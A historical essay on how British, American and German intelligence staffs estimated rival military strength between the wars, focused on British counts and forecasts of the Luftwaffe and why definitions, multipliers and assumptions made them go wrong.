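# Interwar intelligence estimates of rival military strength: what they got wrong and why

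## What intelligence staffs tried to estimate, and what they had to go on

Between 1919 and 1941, governments and general staffs tried to judge how strong their rivals' armed forces were and how strong they could become. Three sets of estimates bore heavily on the opening of the Second World War. Britain tried to measure the Luftwaffe, the air force that Germany began to build in secret and unveiled in 1935. Britain and the United States both watched the Japanese navy and the separate air services of Japan's army and navy. The German army assessed the Soviet Red Army before attacking it in June 1941. "Interwar" here covers the years until the countries in each case went to war, which was September 1939 for Britain and Germany, June 1941 for Germany and the Soviet Union, and December 1941 for the Western powers and Japan.

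Intelligence staffs erred in both directions. Wark (2010), in *The Ultimate Enemy*, describes how British agencies first greatly underestimated German rearmament and then greatly overestimated it. Pyke (2016), in *Blinded by the Rising Sun*, finds that American officers judged Japan's industry and strategic position accurately but underrated its tactics and technology. According to Megargee's *Rejecting Catastrophe*, the German army estimated that the Red Army had 2 million men when it had more than 5 million. Staffs were estimating several different things, and could be right about a rival's factories but wrong about its aircraft.

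### Capability and intention

A capability estimate is a judgement of what a rival could do. Soldiers have disagreed about how far an intelligence officer should also try to judge what the rival intends to do. Kehm's *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, an American paper of the 1950s, describes how the US Army changed its position. Its older doctrine told the officer to work out the enemy's mission and deduce the enemy's likely moves from that. After the First World War, the army decided that this demanded too much clairvoyance and came close to urging officers to guess the worst and stake everything on that guess. Under the new "capabilities doctrine", the intelligence officer listed what the enemy was able to do, adding relative probabilities where he had evidence for them, and the commander tested each of his own options against each of these capabilities. Shortly before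 the Second World War, an instructor at the army's staff school argued for this approach by citing a German general in the First World War who had changed his mind four times in a day and issued three different orders.

Kehm was replying to a critic of the doctrine, a Colonel Kirtland, who complained that a commander who planned on capabilities alone would need superior forces and would always decide conservatively. Kehm granted that both questions needed study but insisted that a capability holds only for stated circumstances. An analyst can say how many bombers a rival will own by a given year while knowing little about his own side's plans, but he can't say what those bombers will achieve without knowing what opposition they will meet.

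Any forecast of military strength still involves judging intentions. The number of aircraft a country will have in three years depends partly on how many its government means to build, and the government may not have decided.

### Five parts of capability

Intelligence staffs first tried to estimate how many men, ships, divisions and aircraft a rival had. For air forces the usual measure was first-line strength, meaning the aircraft held by operational units, excluding reserves and trainers, though countries defined it differently. Staffs could in principle count all these things, but in practice they compiled an order of battle, a list of the rival's units with their size, equipment and location. They then multiplied the number of units they had identified by the number of aircraft they inferred each one held.

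Even counting aircraft required a definition. In 1933 and 1934, when Germany had few military aircraft, British observers argued over how many of its civil aircraft could serve as bombers and fighters, and each defined "convertible" differently. *British Estimates of German Military Strength and Intentions 1934-1939* (Purves, 1966) collects their figures. The Air Ministry put the number at about 250. Captain Guest, a Member of Parliament, gave 1,099 in March 1934 and 1,800 that July. Lord Rothermere's newspapers printed a figure of roughly 2,400, a third more than the Air Ministry's estimate of the entire licensed German fleet.

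Striking power is the damage a force can do to a target. For a bomber force, it depends on range, bomb load, accuracy, the defences it faces, and serviceability (the share of aircraft fit to fly on a given day). Analysts could not count striking power, so they had to calculate it from assumptions, several of them about their own country's defences.

Equipment performance covers the speed, range, armour or hitting power of a particular weapon. Only someone who has the weapon can measure these. Without it, intelligence staffs had to rely on photographs, manufacturers' claims and what observers could see from the edge of an airfield. Pyke warns that even a true figure can mislead, because an aircraft's top speed varies greatly with altitude, and comparing two aircraft requires knowing many other characteristics.

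Estimates of a rival's skill, meaning its training, tactics and leadership, depended on the observer's judgement. He might watch an exercise, or follow a war the rival was fighting elsewhere, and then had to decide how much of what he saw would apply against a different enemy.

Mobilisation capacity is the ability to raise, equip and replace forces after war begins. Intelligence staffs could observe some of the resources this required, since trade figures showed imports of raw materials and visitors could see factories. The rest depended on how much hardship a government would impose on civilians to turn those resources into divisions and aircraft, and on how fast it could do so under attack.

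### The estimators

The intelligence staffs were small. Air Intelligence, the branch of the British Air Ministry that estimated German air strength, had just under 40 officers between the wars, spread over some 25 sub-units, according to a symposium talk by the historian Sebastian Cox, printed in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Air Intelligence* (1997). Between a third and a half of them were retired officers whom the ministry had re-employed. The branch divided its work by country, and a single sub-section handled everything German, from the order of battle and aircraft production to the choice of bombing targets. By 1945 the branch had more than 700 officers.

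A separate body, the Industrial Intelligence Centre under Desmond Morton, studied the German war economy. Both supplied intelligence to the Chiefs of Staff, the committee of the three service heads that advised the Cabinet. Wark (1984), in *British Military and Economic Intelligence*, found that for most of the decade the committee collected details from each department but made little attempt to synthesise them. Nobody was assigned to check the Air Ministry's aircraft totals against what German industry could build and sustain.

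The Foreign Office in effect ran a rival intelligence service. Its permanent head, Sir Robert Vansittart, had private informants in Germany, including one inside the German Air Ministry. Purves dates the split between Foreign Office and British Air Ministry estimates to 1934. Foreign Office officials also briefed journalists and Winston Churchill, who was then out of office, so a newspaper report or speech in Parliament that appeared to confirm a Foreign Office figure might have been based on information from the Foreign Office itself.

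In the United States, the navy had the Office of Naval Intelligence and the army had the Military Intelligence Division. Their reports served officers who expected a long war of attrition against Japan, and Pyke connects this expectation with the attention they paid to Japanese industry. Money was short when a new colonel took over the army's division in January 1931, because of interwar austerity and the Depression, according to DVIDS's *Col. Smith Becomes Assistant Chief of Staff, G-2*. In Germany, Foreign Armies East (Fremde Heere Ost), a section of the army general staff, assessed the Red Army, mainly for that staff's planners.

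### The sources

Most of what these offices knew came from attachés, the officers whom a country posts to its embassies to report on the host's forces. An attaché worked openly, attending manoeuvres, visiting bases when invited and talking to his hosts, so he saw what they chose to show him. In June 1933 an official of the German Air Ministry told the British air attaché, Group Captain Herring, that it was useless to try to keep air rearmament secret. When London protested, the official withdrew the statement. The information was true, but Herring remained convinced that the German government had staged the conversation to see how Britain would react.

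The attaché's training also limited him. Pyke notes that the US Army never sent an air specialist to Tokyo and left an infantry or artillery officer to report on both Japanese air services. The nine naval attachés who served there between the wars lacked the training to spot subtle changes in naval doctrine and technology, though the navy eventually added an assistant for air matters.

How much intelligence staffs learned depended more on access than on cunning. In the 1920s the American naval attaché could write to the Japanese Navy Ministry, ask how many aircraft it had and receive a full answer. The ministry once replied that its number of reserve air personnel was "difficult to express" in figures. When the attaché asked for a meeting, a somewhat embarrassed officer explained that there were none. Americans toured Japanese aircraft factories in 1925, spoke freely to designers and workmen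 and came home with floor layouts. Such visits revealed manufacturing methods and, roughly, the scale of output, but not what the same factory would make ten years later. After war broke out with China in 1937, Japan ended almost all of this access.

The press filled some of the gaps. American attachés in Tokyo in the early 1920s relied on English- and Japanese-language newspapers and the Japanese navy's professional publications, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security organisation. These sources were useful for learning about doctrine and announced programmes. Information about the German air force was harder to get in the 1930s, because Germany treated sending it abroad as a form of high treason. *The German Air Force* (1939), a trade-journal estimate, said that no subject attracted wilder misstatements and that it was very difficult to separate the probably true from the certainly false.

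Secret agents could report on things no visitor would see, such as budgets and production plans, but the people who used their reports could seldom check them. Theft at least produced original documents. In September 1929, according to the Densho Encyclopedia, the Office of Naval Intelligence broke into the New York office of a Japanese naval inspector to get information on aircraft and weapons.

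Radio interception, the newest source, did not require anyone to read the messages. An analyst could study who transmitted to whom, when and how often, and infer the units behind the traffic. In 1930 a handful of American listeners on Guam used this method to work out that the whole Japanese fleet had put to sea for an exercise, while the naval attaché in Tokyo noticed nothing unusual. British listeners used it against the Luftwaffe from 1935, chiefly to identify long-range units, though it did not show how well a squadron flew. They could hear the wireless sets of the heavier aircraft, but the short-range voice radio of German fighters did not carry to Britain, and regular interception of it began only in the summer of 1940.

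Before the war, Air Intelligence had no fully developed technical section to study enemy equipment, and it had little photographic reconnaissance. One squadron leader was responsible for photographic reconnaissance in 1939, and until 1938 the RAF had relied on the army to interpret its pictures. The few covert flights over Germany just before the war did not provide systematic coverage.

### How a figure goes wrong

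An analyst with this material still had to give a number, and there were two legitimate ways to choose it. A best estimate is the figure he thinks most likely to be near the truth. If reports put a neighbour's bombers anywhere between 400 and 900 and he thinks 600 is most likely, he reports 600. A worst-case assumption is the figure that would be most dangerous if true, however unlikely it is, so an officer planning air-raid shelters works from 900. Planners need both figures, but it does harm when a minister takes 900 to be the staff's best estimate.

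Analysts also distort estimates unintentionally, for example by mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival shares their own side's organisation, reasoning or limits. If an analyst's own air force keeps one aircraft in reserve for every two in its squadrons, he may assume, with no other evidence, that a neighbour with 600 bombers in its squadrons has another 300 in reserve. Pyke finds that mirror-imaging led to large miscalculations about the Japanese navy in some areas but reasonable assessments in others, presumably because navies facing similar problems sometimes reach similar answers.

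A national stereotype is a fixed belief about a people that is used in place of evidence about its forces, as when an officer who has never seen the neighbour's pilots fly reports that they are bad with machines. Policy fit is the tendency of an estimate to move towards what existing plans or leaders require. For example, when the treasury has paid for 600 fighters, successive drafts of the bomber estimate may fall from 750 to 600. These causes are hard to tell apart from the number alone. An officer with no evidence may write the same low figure as one with a prejudice, so historians have to read the reports to see what each officer knew.

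### Scoring an old estimate

Historians check estimates against the rival's own records, which come from captured files or from archives that governments later opened. They use material such as the war diaries and situation reports in the RAF's *Translations from Captured German Documents*. The record is patchy, and most of the Luftwaffe's operational files did not survive the war. The first broad British account of the force, *The Rise and Fall of the German Air Force* (1948), came from Air Intelligence, which was therefore helping to judge its own estimates. Verdicts also change as files open. In 1966 Purves, using published documents with a gap between June 1934 and February 1938, concluded that the British government had been well informed about most aspects of German rearmament. Wark later studied the unpublished papers and reached a much harsher verdict.

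The more common trap is to compare unlike things. The official history of the RAF has an appendix, which the HyperWar Foundation's *First-line Aircraft* reproduces, that gives the RAF 1,911 first-line aircraft on 3 September 1939 and Germany 4,131. That looks like odds of more than two to one. But the British figure is establishment, the number of aircraft that squadrons were supposed to hold, while the German one is actual strength and includes 552 transports. Overy (1984), in *German Air Strength 1933 to 1939*, uses a narrower measure, serviceable first-line combat aircraft, and arrives at 2,893. He was correcting Churchill's biographer Martin Gilbert, who had written that Germany had at least 4,300 first-line aircraft that month. How bad an error 4,300 would be depends on the yardstick:

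| What the German count includes | Aircraft, September 1939 | 4,300 is too high by |
|---|---|---|
| All first-line aircraft (HyperWar Foundation) | 4,131 | 4% |
| The same, less 552 transports | 3,579 | 20% |
| Serviceable first-line combat aircraft (Overy) | 2,893 | 49% |

The 686 aircraft in the last step down were probably mostly under repair, though the definition of a combat type may also differ between the two sources.

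People at the time knew that differing definitions distorted estimates. *In the Air*, a New Zealand column of April 1941, passed on Major Oliver Stewart's explanation that published figures for German air strength ran from 3,000 to about 50,000 because some writers had confused first-line with total strength. But definitions do not explain every error. In July 1940 a *Sunday Times* expert, whose figures reached New Zealand readers in the report *Air Strength*, put Germany's first-line strength at 18,000 aircraft, including some 3,000 troop-carriers. Luftwaffe records for 1 August show 4,549, including 375 transports. Although both totals are described as first-line and include transports, the estimate is about four times the recorded figure.

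A total can also be right by accident. If an enemy has forty units of fifteen aircraft, an analyst who believes it has fifty units of twelve will get the total of 600 right but misplace much of the force. The German army underestimated the Red Army's manpower by more than half, but Megargee adds that it overestimated by 30 to 50 per cent the number of units in the western districts, where the Germans planned to destroy the Red Army.

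## How many aircraft Britain thought Germany had

Wark divides British intelligence on Germany between 1933 and 1939 into four phases. Until 1935, German secrecy kept the estimates small and uncertain. A honeymoon followed in 1935 and 1936, when the Luftwaffe was no longer secret and its officers talked fairly freely to British ones. From autumn 1936 to autumn 1938, in his account, the agencies were both blind and deeply pessimistic. In the last year of peace they grew confident, which he considers belated and misplaced.

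In the early years, British officials' worst mistake about the size of the Luftwaffe was to underestimate how fast it would grow. The common claim that Britain overestimated the number of German aircraft is true only of some years and some estimators.

### A good count and a poor forecast

The earliest official figures were small. At the start of 1933 the Air Ministry thought Germany had at least 127 high-powered aircraft suitable for military use. A Foreign Office memorandum of February 1934, which Purves summarises, raised the total to 338, including 62 fighters and bombers still under construction. The 276 aircraft already built included 167 fighters and only 67 bombers. The ministry thought the aircraft and their engines rather poor but expected them to match the latest British models soon. *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, a chapter of the RAF's official history, puts the secret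 German force of 1934 at about 400 aircraft, so the ministry's count was, if anything, slightly low.

Germany's plans were harder to discover than its existing aircraft. The French had details of the Rhineland programme, a German production plan of January 1934 that called for 3,715 aircraft during 1934 and 1935. The Germans later raised the figure to 4,021. In October 1934, French officers gave some of their intelligence to the British military attaché in Paris and swore him to secrecy. Officials in London mistakenly printed his despatch and circulated it widely.

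Even an authentic plan would have been a poor guide. *Development of German Air Power, 1933–34*, an official table that runs to 1944 despite its title, gives German output as 1,968 aircraft in 1934 and 3,183 in 1935. The total, 5,151, is well above the programme, though the two periods may not match exactly.

The argument became public on 28 November 1934, when Churchill warned the House of Commons that the German air force would be at least as strong as Britain's within a year and might be nearly twice as strong by 1937. Stanley Baldwin, the Lord President of the Council, replied for the government. He gave two estimates of Germany's total military aircraft, one of 600 and one of not over 1,000, and said the truth probably lay between them. The RAF's first-line strength, at home and overseas, was 880. Baldwin pointed out that the German figures covered all military aircraft, whereas the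 British one excluded a much larger number in reserve, in training and on experimental work. Captured records later showed that Germany had 584 aircraft of operational types in December 1934, so his lower estimate was within 3 per cent.

Baldwin then said that in a year Britain would still have a margin of nearly 50 per cent in Europe, provided that Germany continued its programme without accelerating it and Britain kept to its own. The forecast lapsed within weeks, when Germany adopted a larger programme in January 1935.

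German factories built an average of 31 aircraft a month in 1933, 164 in 1934, 265 in 1935 and 426 in 1936, so any forecast based on current output was bound to be too low. Total output was also a poor measure of fighting strength, because more than half the aircraft built in 1934 were trainers, transports and other non-combat types. An analyst who counted only bombers and fighters, however, would have missed the clearest sign that Germany was preparing to man a much larger force later, which was the number of trainers it was building.

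### Hitler claims parity

In March 1935 Sir John Simon, the Foreign Secretary, and Anthony Eden went to Berlin to discuss an air pact. The German air force had officially existed for only a fortnight. Hitler told them that it was already as strong as the RAF and that he intended it to match the French air force.

No German strength return is known to survive for any date between December 1934 and August 1938, so *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'* estimates the Luftwaffe's strength that month from figures before and after it. Germany had 584 operational aircraft in December and was producing some 200 aircraft of all kinds a month. If all of these had been combat aircraft, three months' production would have brought the total to just under 1,200, but many were trainers, so the chapter puts the ceiling at 1,000. The RAF had at least 3,000 operational aircraft, including reserves.

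Hitler may have been lying, or he may have mistakenly compared Germany's total with Britain's first-line strength. According to the chapter, the second explanation is more likely because Erhard Milch, the state secretary at the German Air Ministry, and others later played the claim down. On that mismatched comparison, his claim of parity was roughly right, since Germany's total was somewhere under 1,000 and Britain's first line was 880.

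The Cabinet believed Hitler, but the Air Staff maintained, correctly, that the RAF was still considerably stronger. The Chief of the Air Staff circulated a paper on the German programme on 17 April, and Vansittart, at the Foreign Office, attacked it within a week. The Air Parity Sub-Committee, which had to work out what equality with Germany would require, first met on 1 May and produced an interim report on 13 May. On 22 May Baldwin admitted to the Commons, "Where I was wrong was in my estimate of the future," and added that the only facts he could offer came from Hitler himself.

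Baldwin said his November 1934 estimate had been wrong, but that estimate was conditional, and its condition had not been met. The real change was that ministers now believed Hitler's account of Germany's current air strength over their own Air Staff's. The Cabinet was right that Germany was expanding faster than anyone had expected. Its mistaken belief about German strength in March 1935 also led it to order aircraft sooner than the better-informed Air Staff wanted, which was the more prudent policy.

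Britain based the size of its new air programme on Hitler's stated aim of parity with France. The British estimated the French first line at 1,500 aircraft and expected Germany to reach that number by March 1937, so they planned to have 1,512 aircraft in the home-based RAF by the same date. The Air Staff had proposed a deadline of March 1939, arguing that even if Germany had 1,500 first-line aircraft in 1937, it would need two more years to make the force ready for war. Churchill repeatedly attacked the estimate of 1,500 German aircraft as too low. Göring had claimed that Germany would have 2,000 by the end of 1935.

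A straight line between the 584 aircraft of December 1934 and the 2,847 first-line aircraft (excluding transports) of August 1938 gives rough estimates of 1,200 for the end of 1935 and 2,000 for March 1937. The two counts were not made on quite the same basis, and growth was surely uneven. Still, these estimates suggest that Göring's boast was far too high for its date and that the Air Staff's forecast for 1937 was too low by perhaps a quarter. Churchill was probably more accurate than the officials about the pace of growth, but they were more accurate about the Luftwaffe's strength when he spoke in November 1934.

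The Air Staff settled on 1,500 aircraft because it believed Germany could not support a larger first line by 1937 with the necessary reserves, maintenance organisation and trained men. The RAF thought an air force should grow only as fast as it could provide this support, and the Air Staff assumed that German airmen would do the same. The assumption also suited the Air Staff, which opposed a rapid expansion of the RAF because it feared that novices would swamp the skilled men.

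That fear was reasonable. France had placed panic orders between 1933 and 1935, and by 1938 its air force was full of aircraft unfit to fight the Germans. But the argument, though sound for Britain's own expansion, was not evidence of how Germany would expand.

### Christie and the source called "X"

Once the Luftwaffe was official, some of the old awkwardness disappeared. Don, the British air attaché, wrote home in March 1935 that after his frank discussions in Berlin he would cause no embarrassment "if I happen to see a war aeroplane". But an attaché could still see only aircraft that existed, and the Air Ministry needed to know about organisation and plans.

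Much of the Foreign Office's intelligence on German aircraft came through Group Captain Malcolm Christie, who had been air attaché in Berlin from 1927 to 1930. From 1933 he supplied it with intelligence on Germany, particularly on the Luftwaffe. His informant appears in the files as "X", a common code name. One biographer of Vansittart wrongly identified X as Carl Goerdeler, a German politician and opponent of Hitler. X may have been Vansittart's informant inside the German Air Ministry, who according to Purves supplied the German air estimates and "particulars of construction", but that description alone does not prove it.

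On 12 February 1936 the Air Ministry received a document from X describing how the German air force was organised in December 1935. The ministry sent him questions, and by 10 March it had his answers and some notes on German aero-engines. In July he sent a report on new engines and military aircraft. The ministry's deputy director of intelligence wrote to the Foreign Office about the German air force in September. In October, nearly eight months after the first document arrived, the Committee of Imperial Defence, where ministers and service chiefs planned for war, received a paper with a restricted circulation.

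The next year, X's information circulated faster. His notes on the German programme were dated 31 May 1937, and a Cabinet paper of 6 July on German air rearmament, again sent to a restricted list, included his information. By then the Air Ministry was receiving the reports through Sir Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet Secretary.

Unlike a count of aircraft on an airfield, an organisation table shows an analyst how many units a rival means to form and in what order, so he can check whether each new unit he identifies belongs to the plan. The 1936 questionnaire shows that the Air Ministry took X seriously, even though he came through a department it had been quarrelling with for two years. But X's material on plans had the same weakness as the Rhineland programme. It described the German government's intentions on a given day, and the government had already shown how quickly it could change them.

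### The estimates of 1938 and 1939

German strength returns are available again from August 1938, so later estimates can be compared with firmer figures than a straight-line estimate. Two sets of official figures cover the weeks before the Munich Agreement of 30 September. *Development of German Air Power, 1933–34* gives 2,928 first-line aircraft on 1 August, including 81 transports. The appendix that the HyperWar Foundation reproduces gives 3,307 on 30 September, including 308 transports.

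A count of all aircraft would have shown that the Luftwaffe had grown by 13 per cent in two months, but without the transports it had grown by 5 per cent, from 2,847 aircraft to 2,999.

By this time the RAF could count German units by intercepting their radio traffic, without relying on what anyone chose to tell it. Cox's *A Comparative Analysis of RAF and Luftwaffe Intelligence* describes how German bombers and transports used their unit markings as radio call signs, which allowed the interception service to identify their units. Cox judges that the service built up a reasonably accurate picture of the Luftwaffe's units and numbers before the war. The Germans changed their codes when war broke out, but the British had learned so much about units and airfields that they had re-identified most of the operational units by the end of 1939. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that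 Air Intelligence imagined thousands of aircraft. It had a sound list of units, and its mistakes lay more in its assumptions about each unit, the reserves behind it and what the bombers could do.

Newspapers and journals had no such list, and their figures varied much more. The Spectator's *Germany's Air Strength* (1939) summarised an *Economist* article from that April that compared two methods of calculation. One gave Germany 5,500 to 6,000 first-line aircraft that it could have mobilised at the end of 1938, not counting at least 750 more seized in Czechoslovakia. The other, which the article called more usual, used German, Italian and American information and gave 3,200 to about 4,200.

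Germany's recorded strength was 3,307 aircraft in September 1938 and a little over 4,100 a year later. The wider range from the usual method contained the right answer. The higher calculation was at least two-thirds too high for September 1938, and even its lower end would have been about a third too high a year later. Much of the gap probably comes from the word "mobilisable", since a count of every aircraft a country might fly in wartime would include reserves and perhaps trainers.

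Purves concluded that government estimates of the Luftwaffe were usually closer to the truth than those of the press or private Members of Parliament. The evidence from 1934 and 1939 supports him on totals, and the *Sunday Times* figure of 18,000 in July 1940 is the extreme case of press error. Churchill's accuracy is harder to judge. Gilbert offered a figure of 4,300 as proof that Churchill's long-term predictions were right, but Overy's correction removes that proof. The correction does not affect Churchill's stronger argument that official forecasts allowed too little for acceleration.

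The official British history of the RAF gives two different totals for German aircraft in September 1939. The chapter lists 3,609 aircraft and 552 transports, or 4,161 in all, while the appendix gives 4,131. The first total is for 2 September and the second for 3 September, which may explain the difference, but it could equally be a copying error. Both totals differ from Overy's by far more than 30 aircraft.

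In the first month of the war, whether the German first line grew or shrank depended on whether transports were counted. Between 2 and 30 September it fell from 4,161 to 3,990 aircraft with transports included, but rose from 3,609 to 3,763 without them. The number of transports fell from 552 to 227, perhaps because the Germans returned borrowed aircraft to training schools once the campaign in Poland was nearly over.

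The RAF had 1,911 first-line aircraft, 1,476 at home and 435 overseas, so the odds against Britain also depended on whether a minister counted all of them or only those at home.

| German aircraft, early September 1939 | For each first-line RAF aircraft worldwide | For each first-line RAF aircraft at home |
|---|---|---|
| 4,161, including transports | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 3,609, excluding transports | 1.9 | 2.4 |
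| 2,893 serviceable combat aircraft (Overy) | 1.5 | 2.0 |

A speaker could therefore put the odds anywhere between three to two and nearly three to one without making up any figures. Overy's count best shows what Germany could fly, but comparing it with the British figures in the table is no fairer, because those are establishment figures. A proper comparison would also need the number of serviceable British aircraft on the same day.

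### German boasts and guided tours

German leaders hid their air force while it was weak and exaggerated its strength once it was public. Besides making the claims of 1935, they used less direct methods. On 26 October 1938 the *Essener National-Zeitung*, a newspaper close to Göring, printed with approval an Italian estimate that Germany had had 3,000 first-line aircraft at the time of Munich. In this case the estimate was accurate, as the returns show 2,999 aircraft, excluding transports.

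The German authorities were less honest when they told the editor of an American aeronautical journal that they were building 800 aircraft a month. The *Economist* article called 800 too high for the end of 1938 and 600 more probable even in April 1939. According to *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, British output drew level with German output only at the outbreak of war, at nearly 800 a month.

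An exaggerated production figure was more useful to Germany than an exaggerated figure for first-line strength. Foreign listeners could count aircraft by their radio call signs, but they could not check factory output that way, and a high rate of output implied that Germany could replace any losses. The American editor concluded that at 800 aircraft a month, Germany could replace its whole first line in four months.

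Germany showed its aircraft production to foreign visitors. The British engine designer Roy Fedden went there in June and September 1937, and a summary of his reports ended up in the Cabinet's files. In August 1938 General Joseph Vuillemin, the head of the French air force, toured Luftwaffe stations and aircraft works. At a Heinkel factory his hosts showed him the He 100, an experimental fighter that never entered service as a standard fighter, and spoke as if it were in mass production. Vuillemin returned convinced that his own air force would not last a fortnight.

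The American aviator Charles Lindbergh had also inspected German airfields and factories as an honoured guest. In September 1938, at the height of the Czechoslovak crisis, he told Joseph Kennedy, the American ambassador in London, in writing that German air strength was greater than that of all other European countries combined.

The effect of these tours is difficult to judge. Vuillemin's tour confirmed what he already believed. In March, five months before his visit, he had predicted that the French air force would be destroyed quickly, and he had good reason to, because the aircraft he commanded were obsolete. Lindbergh's fame gave him influence with diplomats and politicians, but he could not have counted the Luftwaffe from the selection of stations and factories he saw, and British Air Intelligence had its list of units to go by.

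The effect was probably greater on opinion than on the official totals. *The German Air Force*, the 1939 trade-journal estimate, said that statements about Germany's alleged superiority in the air had helped form opinion at the time of Munich.

Britain had tried something similar with the expansion it announced in July 1934, which put nearly all its money into first-line aircraft and set aside only £1.2 million over five years for reserves. *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'* describes the aircraft as mostly "for the shop-window". Ministers hoped the announcement alone would deter Hitler, but he responded over the following year by speeding up his own programme. Each government was publishing first-line figures partly to influence the other, which made the figures an even worse guide to how long either air force could fight.

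### Twelve aircraft or nine

The longest-lasting error came from how Air Intelligence counted the aircraft in a Staffel, the Luftwaffe's basic flying unit and roughly the counterpart of a British squadron. Air Intelligence multiplied the number of Staffeln it had identified by twelve. Each Staffel had an establishment of twelve aircraft, but only nine were first-line and the other three were a reserve.

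A bomber formation of nine Staffeln thus appeared in the British estimate with 108 first-line aircraft instead of 81. The listeners had identified and located the units correctly, but the estimate overstated the strength of each by a third.

The same rule distorted comparisons with the RAF. British squadrons also had an immediate reserve of four or five aircraft each, but the appendix reproduced by the HyperWar Foundation shows that official British first-line totals left it out until after June 1944. An analyst who compared the two totals therefore counted the German reserve but not the British one. If he then added a separate allowance for German reserves, he risked counting the same three aircraft per Staffel twice.

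By the summer of 1940, Britain's estimate of German reserves had become less accurate than its estimate of front-line strength. In June, Air Intelligence credited Germany with 5,000 front-line aircraft and 7,000 in reserve. Cox puts the actual figures at about 2,000 and 1,000. The British may have been mirror-imaging, or assuming that Germany's plans resembled their own, since the RAF's programme of February 1936 aimed for reserves equal to 225 per cent of front-line strength. However, the similarity is only suggestive.

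The error in Britain's front-line estimate is less clear than Cox's figures suggest. He compares an estimate of 5,000 aircraft with an actual strength of 2,000, but does not define the 2,000. *Development of German Air Power, 1933–34* gives 4,119 first-line aircraft on 29 June 1940 without transports and 4,476 with them. The estimate was 21 or 12 per cent above those totals, compared with 150 per cent above Cox's. Cox's figure must cover a much narrower class of aircraft, and that difference accounts for most of the apparent error.

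Decrypted German signals led Air Intelligence to revise its estimate in July, but the dispute over totals continued inside the government. Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, doubted the Air Ministry's figures, and Churchill gave the problem to a judge, Sir John Singleton. Singleton's confidential report of 3 January covered how to estimate the German air force's strength and compare it with the RAF's (Singleton 1941). A day later, Lindemann wrote Churchill a minute on the judge's interim findings (Lindemann 1941).

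A judge was well suited to settling this dispute, though an unusual choice for a question of military intelligence. The departments were arguing from largely the same evidence, and they needed someone to ask each of them what it meant by a first-line aircraft.

The inquiry introduced the figure of nine aircraft per Staffel, with the other three counted as reserve. If the June estimate of 5,000 had depended wholly on the old multiplier of twelve, the new one would have cut it to 3,750. That is lower than the German returns, presumably because the returns recorded all the aircraft that units held, including their reserves. According to Churchill's later account, Singleton concluded that the ratio of the German air force to the British was roughly four to three.

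## What Britain thought the German bombers could do

Even if Singleton had settled how many aircraft Germany had, ministers would not have known what those aircraft could do to London. The Air Ministry calculated the weight of bombs Germany could drop per day by multiplying the number of bombers, the share fit to fly, the weight of bombs each could carry and the number of flights each could make in a day. Planners then had to assume how much of that weight would hit anything important and how people under attack would behave.

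In 1934 the RAF thought Germany could drop up to 150 tons of bombs a day on England if it occupied the Low Countries. The estimate rose to 600 tons by 1936 and 700 by 1939, with a possible peak of 3,500. In June 1940 it reached 4,800. Some of the rise reflected real gains in German strength, because Germany had built more bombers and by June 1940 held airfields just across the Channel. Much of the rest came from assumptions about how Germany would use its bombers.

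### The knock-out blow

British fear of a sudden, decisive air attack was older than the Luftwaffe. Byford's *Fair Stood the Wind for France?* traces the fear to 1923, when a committee under Lord Salisbury recommended a home air force of fifty-two squadrons to match the strongest air force within striking distance, which was France's. British planners kept the idea of a "knock-out blow" when Germany replaced France as the likely enemy. They had little evidence about bombing. John Slessor, who became the Air Ministry's deputy director of plans in 1937, later admitted that before 1939 "we really knew nothing about air warfare".

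The German version of the argument assumed that Germany would strike Britain at the start of a war with most of its bombers, carrying full loads and flying from bases within range. It also assumed that most of them would get past the defences, and that civilian morale would then collapse and the government would have to give in. According to Williamson Murray's *The Luftwaffe*, the Chiefs of Staff warned ministers in March 1938 that in a war over Czechoslovakia the whole German air force might concentrate on Britain, as the most promising way to win.

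A staff that counted the bombers perfectly could still be wrong about any of these premises, and the conclusion needed all of them.

### What the Luftwaffe planned to attack

German airmen did believe in bombing cities and factories, and British officers who thought so had good grounds. In May 1933 Robert Knauss, who worked for the airline Lufthansa, proposed a fleet of 400 four-engined bombers to deter Poland and France, and argued that air attack would break the morale of a divided society sooner than that of a united one. He later ran the Luftwaffe's Air War College, where nearly every lecture dealt with strategic bombing, meaning attacks on an enemy's economy and population rather than its forces in the field. Murray concludes that most Luftwaffe leaders thought strategic bombing was an air force's main mission.

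The Luftwaffe's doctrine was more cautious. Its 1935 manual followed the thinking of Walther Wever, the chief of staff, who wanted air operations to serve the wider war. The air force was to win air superiority, support the army and navy, attack industry and cut the enemy's front off from its rear. Commanders were to attack industry only if doing so could affect the war quickly, if land and naval operations had prepared the way, if the fighting had reached a stalemate, or if nothing else could be decisive. Wever warned that attacks on industry might take effect too late to help the army and navy.

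Germany's plans of 1938 used the air force mainly to support the war on land. In an invasion of Czechoslovakia, two air fleets were to destroy the Czech air force, hinder mobilisation and support the army's advance, and only then attack the population. In the west, the air staff gave priority to attacking the French air force and stopping the Allies from breaking through the German frontier defences. Germany faced a land war from the first day, and bombing London would not have helped if the German army had lost on the frontier.

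Air Intelligence had no access to these plans, but it kept interpreting German moves as preparations for an air attack on Britain even after the war had given it better evidence. On 2 May 1940 Wing Commander Inglis wrote that the expected invasion of Holland would be a first step in encircling the British Isles with air bases. On 15 May, with the German offensive in the west under way, Group Captain Elmhirst, the head of the German section, said it aimed to capture bases for attacking England and to place fighters and anti-aircraft guns west of the Ruhr. Cox doubts that British army intelligence agreed. The Luftwaffe did later use the captured airfields to attack England, but Germany's main aim was to defeat France, and Elmhirst had mistaken a consequence of the campaign for its purpose. This looks like mirror-imaging, since the RAF was organised for independent air campaigns and had little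 capacity to support an army.

### Aircraft, crews and distance in 1938

The premise that Germany could send most of its bombers was false in early August 1938 but close to true by late September, at least for the aircraft. Murray gives the August figures, and the September figures come from a German return in *The Eve of the War*, a chapter of the British official history of home defence.

| German bombers, excluding dive-bombers | August 1938 | 26 September 1938 |
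|---|---|---|
| Share of aircraft serviceable | 49% | 92% (1,040 of 1,128) |
| Fully trained crews | 378 | 744 |
| Partly trained crews | 411 | 427 |

The Luftwaffe raised its serviceability by drastically cutting flying and training. The jump in fully trained crews is therefore odd, and the two returns may define a trained crew differently. On the September figures, Germany had enough fully trained crews for 66 per cent of its bombers. A British planner who assumed that 80 per cent of the bombers could fly on the first day would have underestimated the number of serviceable aircraft and overestimated the number of fully trained crews.

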